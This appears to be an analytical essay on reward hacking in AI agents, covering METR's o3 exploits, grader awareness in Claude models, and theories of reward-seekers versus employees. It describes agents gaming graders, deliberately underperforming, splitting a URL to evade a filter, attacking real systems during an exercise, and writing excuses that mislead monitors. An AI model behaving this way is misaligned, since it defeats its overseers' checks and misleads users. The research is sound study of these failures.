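Some behaviour that looks like grader-following may have a different motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that production o3's deliberate underperformance seemed to depend partly on the threatened consequences, such as losing capabilities or not being deployed. Højmark and colleagues use a definition of reward-seeking that includes models that satisfy a grader only as a means to some other end, so their measurements cannot establish whether reward is the agent's goal.

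Another possible explanation is that as a model gets better at programming, it associates code more closely with graders than with users or company leaders. This is less likely because the grader's advantage also grew in most of the ten sets of tasks that embed coding in ethical conflicts, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the explanation more directly by setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, but they have not yet run that test.

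## Whether language-model agents know what the designer intended

The CoastRunners boat followed its grader with no way of knowing that anyone would object. The online essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent language models are different, because they often reason about how they are evaluated and misbehave on purpose.

Testing this claim is easier if we separate four things that "knowing the intent" can mean. The agent that copied twelve expected prices into a postage function can state the intent if, when asked what the function is for, it answers that the function should give correct postage for any parcel. It represents the intent while acting if that information is active in its computation as it writes down the prices. It recognizes a violation if it also classes the table of prices as something the programmer would reject.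 It disregards the intent if it recognizes the violation before submitting the table and submits it anyway.

One question is enough to find out whether a model can state the designer's intent, but not whether it disregarded that intent when it acted. Similarly, a driver who can recite the speed limit may have forgotten it while speeding, and has disregarded it only if they saw the sign, checked the speedometer and kept going. Showing that a model disregarded the intent requires evidence about what it represented before it acted, or about how it behaves when the intent becomes clearer.

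### METR's report on o3

METR argued in an influential June 2025 report that models know they are cheating. It had run models on HCAST, its general task suite, and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The report's figures come from an early version of OpenAI's o3, though METR saw similar behaviour in the released version.

On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They found gaming in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found many failed attempts at gaming. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a high score there is little evidence of gaming. For HCAST, METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspected cheating, which people then reviewed. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, the Claude reviewer alone found two more, and the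 search for high scores alone found one, so METR may have missed a good deal of gaming.

METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of HCAST runs but more than 30% of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function on RE-Bench made o3 more likely to think of bypassing it, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software around the model.

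One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer, then timed the program and compared its output with that answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running scoring process for the answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the recorded time was close to zero.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploit plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intentions. The ten answers show that o3 judged that one plan consistently, but they don't measure how often it would say its exploits go against the user's intentions.

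METR also tried stating its wishes more clearly by adding one of four instructions to the prompt for a task called Optimize LLM Foundry. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to game the task. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to game it in 14 of 20 runs.

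A result of 14 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%, so METR's experiment could have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI's filters sometimes flagged the prompts, and METR reran those, so the true rates were higher than measured if plans to game the task set off the filters. METR also concedes that its high-stakes scenario was contrived and that o3 may have noticed this.

METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, but knows of only one who cheated as the models did. This suggests that the instructions were clear enough for people to follow. It is weaker evidence that people are more honest than the models, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and in rare cases used them. METR acknowledges that people might behave more like the models if they could cheat only through the cleverer exploits.

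### Four explanations for the same behaviour

When o3 games a task and then says that the user would disapprove, at least four explanations are possible.

When an agent departs from the designer's intent, the task may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have forgotten a rule. One RE-Bench task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left the task out of its analysis because it couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the rule or were breaking it to score better.

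The model may have taken the task for a puzzle in which tricks are allowed. METR itself raises this possibility, especially for cybersecurity tasks, which already call for hacking. Models may see games the same way. When Palisade Research had models play a stronger chess program, o3 hacked the chess environment in 88% of runs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper about cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

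Another possibility is that o3 recognized the violation only when METR asked about it. The model would then have compared the plan with the user's intention and judged it afresh, much as a programmer rereading yesterday's code may notice a mistake they missed while writing it.

The last explanation is that the model knew and did it anyway. The four make different predictions:

| Explanation | Clearer instructions | Prompting the agent to reflect as it works | Recognition before acting |
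|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | gaming falls | little change | absent |
| Puzzle | gaming falls if they rule out tricks | little change | sees a trick, but a fair one |
| Hindsight | gaming falls, as they serve as a reminder | gaming falls | absent |
| Disregarded intent | little change | little change | present |

METR's prompt experiment fits the last row best, at least for that task. METR also wrote a classifier to detect gaming in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries, and METR read the 15 highest-scoring cases. In each of them, the reasoning described the exploit much as o3's visible output did. So o3 had planned these exploits, but a plan need not include the judgement that the user would object. o3 could also have disregarded the user's intent without weighing it, because a habit of chasing the score strong enough to override the instructions would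 produce the same results.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two arguments that models cheat at games deliberately. The first is that models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and dismiss legitimate alternatives. A model that states a rule just before breaking it has at least represented the rule. The second argument is that a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again in the same run. This argument is weak. Repetition makes a random slip unlikely, but a child who has misunderstood the rules of a game will also break them repeatedly, and the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon for entire games.

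### Describing a shortcut without condemning it

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of awareness in more runs. They gave seven agents prediction problems with optional shortcuts. In one problem, the agent must predict a number for records from particular users or devices. Because the same users appear in the training data and the public test, the agent can raise its score by looking up each user's average instead of learning the general pattern. The lookup doesn't help on a hidden test with new users.

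Language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs as gaming. Another judge then looked for signs of awareness in the clearest cases. It found them in at least 88% of the gaming runs for six agents, and in every gaming run for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 runs.

These figures overstate how often the agents recognized a violation, because an agent could count as aware just by naming the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its gaming runs, and that description may have been sincere. In half of the runs, the instructions were to get a high public score, with no mention of validity, and looking up a known user's average is a sensible method if future data will come from the same users.

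### Evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5

A model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes each token, can be evidence of what the model represented at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model in June, describes a test in which the model needed figures from a public web address. Its instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt. Mythos 5 wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the address into fragments and rejoined them to get past the filter.

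Anthropic's researchers used a second network to translate the activations into short descriptions. It produced phrases such as "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter" for the fragments. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent things, and that its output shows which concepts the model associated with the situation but does not show that the model was reasoning about them. The command itself is good evidence. Checking a connection does not require a disguised address, so the model had very probably represented the restriction it was evading.

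A more serious case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has misunderstood. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. One model, Mythos 5, had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic had accepted this and said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now says that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

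The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified about 1% as signs of a real system. The model could recognize the evidence, but something in the long transcript kept it from recognizing it or from writing it down.

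The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, and let it continue. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The model went beyond its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. That could suggest disregard, but when the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

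Mythos 5 interpreted mixed evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task, and changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its behaviour is therefore hard to classify as either a misunderstanding or a knowing violation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A weakness of the edited transcripts is that they already contained earlier steps towards the attack, which may have encouraged the model to carry on.

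Another of the incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, is closer to an ordinary misunderstanding. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

All of these models have since been replaced, and their successors behave better in similar tests. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to get around access errors and similar barriers in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6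 Sol. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to models being eager to finish and assuming that they may do anything not clearly prohibited. That diagnosis relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

### How much clearer wording can fix

If some gaming comes from misunderstanding, clearer instructions should remove that part. Let $g_0$ be the rate of gaming before a clarification and $g_1$ the rate after it. If the clarification cures every misunderstanding and causes no new gaming, the share of the original gaming that came from misunderstanding is at most

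$$\frac{g_0 - g_1}{g_0}$$

The true share may be lower, because a clear rule can also deter an agent that understood the intent all along.

In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule warning against the kind of shortcut they had planted. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases. The same calculation applies to these outcomes, although not all of them are gaming.

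| Test | Before | After | Largest share due to misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAITBENCH, all seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% | 10% |
| BAITBENCH, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 39% |
| Office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| Office tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

So unclear permission may explain more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes, but only a small part of the gaming in BAITBENCH. This calculation can fail because the rule did not work as intended on every agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed 8.3 points more often with the rule than without it.

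Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. If agents gamed the tasks because they considered validity only in hindsight, this request should have lowered the gaming rate. The rate was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it, which counts against that explanation in these tasks.

Clearer instructions can correct an agent's misunderstanding, but they help much less when the agent already knows what the designer intended and acts against it. Misunderstanding seems to have caused most of the gaming in the sales task described earlier, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues almost eliminated the gaming by naming the exploit and forbidding it. Optimize LLM Foundry seems more like a case of an agent knowingly acting against the designer's intent. Even an effective instruction may soon lose its effect. When Anthropic's researchers inserted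 a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

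## How agents justify shortcuts in their reasoning

When an agent understands what the designer wanted and games the task anyway, it often writes an argument to justify the shortcut, which a classical policy could not do. The argument may have led to the shortcut, may be an excuse for a choice the model would have made without it, or may have little to do with the choice.

### Common justifications

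Some models justify a shortcut by reasoning that the developers wanted them to take it. In the test where a high score would block its deployment, the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that the developers wanted to see whether it was clever enough to fail on purpose: "So they need cunning to purposely degrade." In Log Falsification, it considered whether the developers were collecting its lies to train a deception detector.

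An agent can also accept a rule but argue that it doesn't apply to its situation. Anthropic published reasoning from an early training snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, which was adding a promotion to a business's social media schedule. The user wanted hashtags kept out of the text because they belonged in the signature. The model considered what a grader would check, although nobody had mentioned one, and decided not to add the signature by hand because the request "does NOT say the post must contain the signature". Newer Claude models made a similar argument in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, stating that the environment wasn't real.

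A model may dismiss a prompt's threat of review as a bluff. In the toy environment described earlier, the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that the dataset was too large for anyone to check: "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

Models also justify shortcuts by playing down the harm. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model to comply with harmful requests and then told it to follow safety principles. It justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would "get people angry, thus raising awareness". In another example, the instructions favoured long-term benefit, but the model recommended a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one, adding "I may not even need it in a year".

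Finally, a model may argue that no honest answer can succeed. A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training took a biosecurity test whose two requirements, read strictly, seemed impossible to satisfy together. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that success at the other "likely can't be literally verified by the grader offline either".

Any of these arguments could be sound, since prompts do contain empty threats and some tasks are impossible. They are more suspicious when the agent could easily have checked but didn't. In another training episode, a user asked Opus 4.8 to publish a lesson automatically on a date that had already passed. The model could have asked the user about the date, but it speculated instead that the grader's clock might be set earlier than its own.

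### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman, reports that among models with visible reasoning, 72% of runs with an exploit included an explicit rationale for it.

The benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps: processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Agents attempt the steps separately or in chains, where later steps need the results of earlier ones. Agents have a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task, and the prompt does not mention monitoring. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these all have honest solutions. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the answers, and fixed rules are used to search the agent's commands and files for exploits. A run can therefore be marked both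 correct and exploitative.

In one log task, o3 found an index that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two commands, while solving the task honestly took about eight. In a data task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

The table shows how often 13 models succeeded at the standard tasks and how often they used an exploit in the standard and harder versions.

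| Model | Success, standard | Exploits, standard | Exploits, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
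| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offer the same exploits but require about twice as much honest work, a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model used the exploits more often in these versions, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable individually. Exploits also became much more common in chains of five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first one whose result the agent can't check for itself.

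Some of these rates seem too precise for the sample sizes. Each model attempted at most 60 separate steps in each family, plus 35 chains in total, so a single exploit should produce a rate above 1% for that family. But the paper lists family rates as low as 0.3% and does not describe any weighting that would explain this. The large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones.

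The 72% figure is harder to assess because the paper does not explain how Thaman coded it. It does not define a rationale, give the number of runs or list the models with visible reasoning. The rules for detecting exploits were checked manually on 100 runs, but the paper reports no such check for rationales. The confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, which would mean about 160 exploits in total across the 13 models on the standard tasks. OpenAI keeps o3's full reasoning private, so the 72% may come mostly from a few other models. The paper calls its sample rationales "verbatim" in one place but "synthetic reconstructions" in its appendix, so they aren't evidence of the models' actual wording.

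Thaman takes the rationales as a sign that many models see exploits as legitimate problem-solving. That is believable for o3's log task, because the index was stored with the task's files and the instructions did not forbid reading it. It is less believable for the invented accuracy figures, because an agent that has skipped the training step has no reason to think its figures are real.

Thaman also tried four ways of hardening the environment. Stricter format checks and write-protected grading files together reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. Removing the grader's files from the agent's reach reduced it to 4.1%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and randomizing intermediate results to 5.2%. All four measures together reduced it to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. If the measures had worked independently, about 1.3% would have remained, so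 they seem to reinforce one another slightly. Much of this reduction comes from removing opportunities, such as an index the agent could copy from, and so doesn't depend on what the agent thinks about copying.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll studied how training can produce justifications. They use the psychological term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. It differs from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. A model could report its thinking accurately and still mislead a reader because the thinking itself was slanted.

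Researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One learned to comply with harmful requests. The others learned to recommend safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. In each of ten rounds, each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. They then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour, and told it to reason through them.

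As training progressed, the models broke the constitution more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, also rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated on a five-point scale. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's.

The best evidence that the arguments were excuses comes from copies of the model trained in opposite directions. One learned to prefer safe options and the other risky ones, and each argued for the kind of option training had rewarded, even when its constitution favoured the opposite.

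In four of the five settings, the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before its analysis of the constitution, which invites the model to justify an answer it has already chosen. With a stricter prompt that simply told them to follow the constitution, the models complied more often on average, but their compliance still fell during training in most settings.

Howe and Carroll next tested whether these arguments could persuade a monitor, a second model that looks for violations. They used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was the same size as the models it checked. It judged each case twice, once with only the answer and once with the reasoning included. In every task, training increased the number of violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning reversed a correct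 verdict in this way in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

The count includes cases where the reasoning misled the monitor but not cases where it helped the monitor catch a violation, so the count doesn't show that a monitor would do better without the reasoning. The models also committed more violations as training went on, which gave the monitor more chances to go wrong. Each experiment ran once, on a single small model. The problem could still matter in practice because, according to Howe and Carroll, AI companies usually monitor their models with much smaller ones. If an excuse misleads a small monitor, the monitor is unlikely to refer the case to a stronger one.

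### Reasons that models don't write down

A monitor also can't read a reason that the model leaves out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models relied on hints without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues found a similar omission in two o3 checkpoints. On tests for reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it.

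Anthropic looked for unwritten thoughts about graders in tens of thousands of training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers recorded the model's activations at fifty random points in each episode and used the tool described earlier to translate them into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether each description referred to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor Opus 4.8's own text mentioned one. In about 0.5%, Opus 4.8 seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader, but this figure includes episodes where the prompt mentioned grading.

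Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise estimates of these rates. Fifty points are also a small part of each episode, so the method could have missed many cases. Anthropic's researchers saw clear examples of written speculation about unmentioned graders in early snapshots of the model, but none in the final model. Given the activation results, though, the final model may still think about graders without writing about them.

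The following month, Anthropic published a more detailed study of a different version of Claude Mythos 5. The study focused on coding tasks, grouped by how easily the model could exploit a language-model grader. The model's awareness of graders increased during training, mainly in the tasks where exploitation was easiest. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the activation tool. Most of the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that a grader existed. Signs that the model was planning to exploit the grader were rarer, and almost all came from the easily exploited tasks.

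The researchers checked the tool's results with a simpler method. They compared the model's activations after the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with those after versions that mentioned training and grading, and used the difference to define a direction. Episodes that the tool had marked as grader-aware lay further along such directions, which makes it less likely that the pattern was an artifact of the tool.

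In one transcript, Mythos 5's written reason for a choice seems not to match its activations. The model was working on a software project whose history contained the finished reference solution, and no rule prevented it from looking. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the solution and justified one choice as being "to match the reference and it's a reasonably concise name". The tool described the activations at that point as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model mentioned neither the reference solution nor the project's history in its final report. That omission is firmer evidence of a problem than the tool's description, because anyone can check it against the transcript.

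### Testing whether a reason caused an action

A stated reason matters causally if the agent would have acted differently without it. An experimenter can measure this as

$$\Delta = P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{reason present}) - P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{reason removed})$$

Suppose the postage agent writes that the user only needs prices for the twelve parcels in the tests, and then copies those prices. The experimenter can delete that sentence and let the model continue from the same point a few hundred times. If the model still copies the prices just as often, the copying didn't depend on the sentence. But the comparison can mislead, because the model may write the same excuse again in different words. The invented results below show why it helps to count the runs where this happens.

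| Copying with the excuse | Copying after deletion | What happened after deletion | Likely role of the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | the excuse rarely returned | it helped to cause the copying |
| 90% | 88% | the excuse rarely returned | the model would have copied anyway |
| 90% | 85% | the excuse returned in 94% of runs; copying fell to 10% in the rest | unclear, but it may have been necessary |

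Another method is to edit the sentence, for example to state that the user will run the function on real parcels. If the copying stops, the agent's choice depends on what it thinks the user needs. This doesn't prove that the original sentence caused the copying, because the edit gave the agent new information.

The experimenter can also return to the point just before the excuse, generate many new continuations, and compare those that contain the excuse with those that don't. This avoids putting unnatural text into the model's reasoning. But a model already inclined to copy the prices may be more likely to write the excuse, so a difference in copying doesn't necessarily mean the excuse caused it.

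An agent may justify a shortcut through motivated reasoning and still be unable to take the shortcut without that justification. In the PyPI incident, biased reasoning sustained Mythos 5's belief that the host was simulated. The attack still seems to have depended on that belief, since the model dropped its plan when an edited transcript plainly contradicted the belief.

Researchers can't test a reason by editing the model's text if the model never wrote that reason down. In its study of Mythos 5, Anthropic instead suppressed the activation directions associated with grader awareness while the model worked on coding tasks. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour, and the reward fell most when the researchers suppressed the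 direction most specific to exploiting a grader.

So the model's unwritten awareness of the grader was affecting what it did. The effects were mostly on presentation, and the researchers saw little change in how the model solved the tasks. They also found little grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside the company. Rewriting training prompts to look more like real use made the same habits less common but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have contributed to the habits.

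### What stated reasons are evidence of

A written plan to exploit a grader is good evidence that the exploit was deliberate. A justification can also be evidence of what the agent knew. For example, an agent that dismisses a threatened review as a bluff has recognized that a reviewer might object.

An agent's justification for a shortcut is weak evidence of its motive. Howe and Carroll's models produced arguments for whichever answer training had rewarded, so a persuasive argument may reveal little about why a model prefers its conclusion. A better test is to change what a model believes and observe what it does, as Højmark and colleagues did.

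The absence of a justification is weak evidence that a run was honest. Suppose that an agent exploits 10% of its tasks, writes a recognizable rationale for 72% of those exploits, and never writes one in an honest run. Among the runs without a rationale, the share that contain an exploit is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.28}{0.10 \times 0.28 + 0.90} \approx 3\%$$

Suppose an agent exploits its task in 10% of its runs and writes a rationale for only 20% of those exploits. Among the runs without such a rationale, the share of exploits would be about 8%, almost as high as the 10% among all runs. A developer who penalizes incriminating reasoning during training risks making the agent write rationales for fewer of its exploits.

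## Reward optimizer or employee: two models of the agent

An agent's written excuse for a shortcut is weak evidence of its motive, so researchers also use general models of what drives an agent. In one model, the agent is an optimizer that pursues reward, a score, or whatever else its training selected for. In the other, it resembles an employee who knows the job, is judged by a crude measure of performance, and cuts corners under pressure. Either model could explain why a coding agent copies twelve expected prices into a postage function, but they differ on what would make it stop.

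### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that training an agent on reward produces an agent that wants reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

The argument starts from the fact that reward in policy-gradient training makes the computations that led to it more likely. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has never been reinforced for seeking the button. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

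The usual reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about that above all else. Selection for reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward. Some algorithms provably converge on the highest-reward policy, but the proofs assume exploration so thorough that no agent in the real world could survive it.

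Turner allowed that agents might acquire weaker, secondary values around reward. The essay also did not analyse pretrained language models. That omission matters because a language model has read about rewards and graders before its first update, whereas an agent that starts from random weights has no thoughts about reward for early training to reinforce. Defending the essay in December 2025, Turner conceded this point and called reward optimizers more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce one spontaneously. On this view, the exploits reported so far are not counterexamples. An agent that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy a specification, but this doesn't show that it values the signal the tests produce.

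The defence works against the strict definition, but much behaviour falls between valuing a signal and merely having bad habits. For example, the late o3 checkpoint gave an odd number because of a reward promised in the metadata. It abandoned the user's task for a score but did not try to interfere with the score itself.

### Fitness-seekers

Mallen (2026) offers a theory of this middle ground in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. Fitness here means how strongly training and deployment decisions favour a pattern of behaviour, and a fitness-seeker is an AI that wants fitness or something very close to it. It might want high reward for the current episode, or the highest return for each single action. Or it might want developers to choose it for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Mallen calls this last kind a deployment influence-seeker.

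Mallen considers such motives plausible because one simple aim works in every training task. An AI that performed well only to serve some distant goal would have to carry extra reasoning that training never uses, and that reasoning might weaken. Fitness-seeking includes wanting to perform well by the training criteria, even without any interest in the reward variable itself, but it excludes rote habits such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests. Mallen's claim is therefore weaker than the one Turner attacks, and the belief-editing experiments on o3 support it, since the late checkpoint's behaviour followed whatever it believed the grader rewarded.

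The theory is hard to test on training behaviour, because every kind of fitness-seeker scores well in training, and a mixture of other motives could by chance do the same. Mallen therefore proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and watch what it does. A pure reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that the developers will then reject it, whereas an influence-seeker should behave well to protect its chance of deployment. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and a model that has encountered artificial tests may doubt it.

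### Effort moves to the measured task

The employee model draws on the economics of incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers go further, like one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

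A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. A worker spends $t_1$ hours a day on a measured task and $t_2$ on an unmeasured one. The worker is content to work eight hours in total, and finds longer or shorter days increasingly unpleasant. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus $a$ for each measured hour, so the worker maximizes

$$a\,t_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 + t_2 - 8)^2$$

Without a bonus, the worker puts in eight hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, and so will spend four on each task if asked. With any bonus $a > 0$, moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises pay without adding work. The worker therefore drops the unmeasured task and spends $8 + a$ hours on the measured one. If the job is worth $10\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ to the employer, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the hours spent on each task, a bonus of 1 makes the worker work an hour longer and reduces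 the value of the job from 40 to 0.

This collapse happens because the worker is indifferent between the tasks. Suppose a conscientious worker also gets satisfaction worth $4\sqrt{t_2}$ from the unmeasured task. Under a bonus, this worker still spends $4/a^2$ hours on that task.

| Bonus | Indifferent worker: measured, unmeasured hours | Value | Conscientious worker: measured, unmeasured hours | Value |
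|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4 | 40 | 0, 8.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 9, 0 | 0 | 5, 4 | 45 |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 0 | 9, 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 12, 0 | 0 | 11.75, 0.25 | 17 |

The conscientious worker needs a small bonus to do the measured task at all, but a large one makes the worker neglect nearly everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the result for the indifferent worker more generally. When the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same time, the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such a bonus would reward speed at the expense of care and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

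For a coding agent, passing the visible tests is the measured task, and handling inputs that no test covers is the unmeasured one. But we would also expect a fitness-seeking agent to neglect the unmeasured task. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also from Redwood Research, Mallen predicts "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever someone can check it and is poor elsewhere. So we can't use an agent's neglect of untested quality to tell which model is right.

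### Terms that nobody writes down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. Employers can't foresee every situation, writing more clauses takes time, and a court may be unable to verify some of what they care about. Reward designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

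Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human carrier whose contract doesn't mention vases either still walks around it. Law and custom supply the missing term, and the carrier expects to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty if the vase breaks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that machines would need some way to consult such outside norms.

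Language models already have much of the knowledge that this robot lacked. METR found that o3 could recognize that one of its planned exploits went against the user's intention. But people under contract also face penalties for breaking the implied terms. A model may know those terms as well as the carrier does but face few of the penalties, which would produce agents that break terms they understand.

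### Where the predictions differ

Neither body of theory was written to forecast the behaviour of coding agents, but each suggests what to expect in five situations.

| Situation | Reward optimizer | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| No grader is present | follows its other motives, or acts as if a grader existed | does roughly what the user asked |
| It can alter the reward itself | does so whenever it can get away with it | seldom does so, even if it cuts corners |
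| The stakes are higher | changes only if the expected reward changes | takes more care if others could suffer, less if its own position is at risk |
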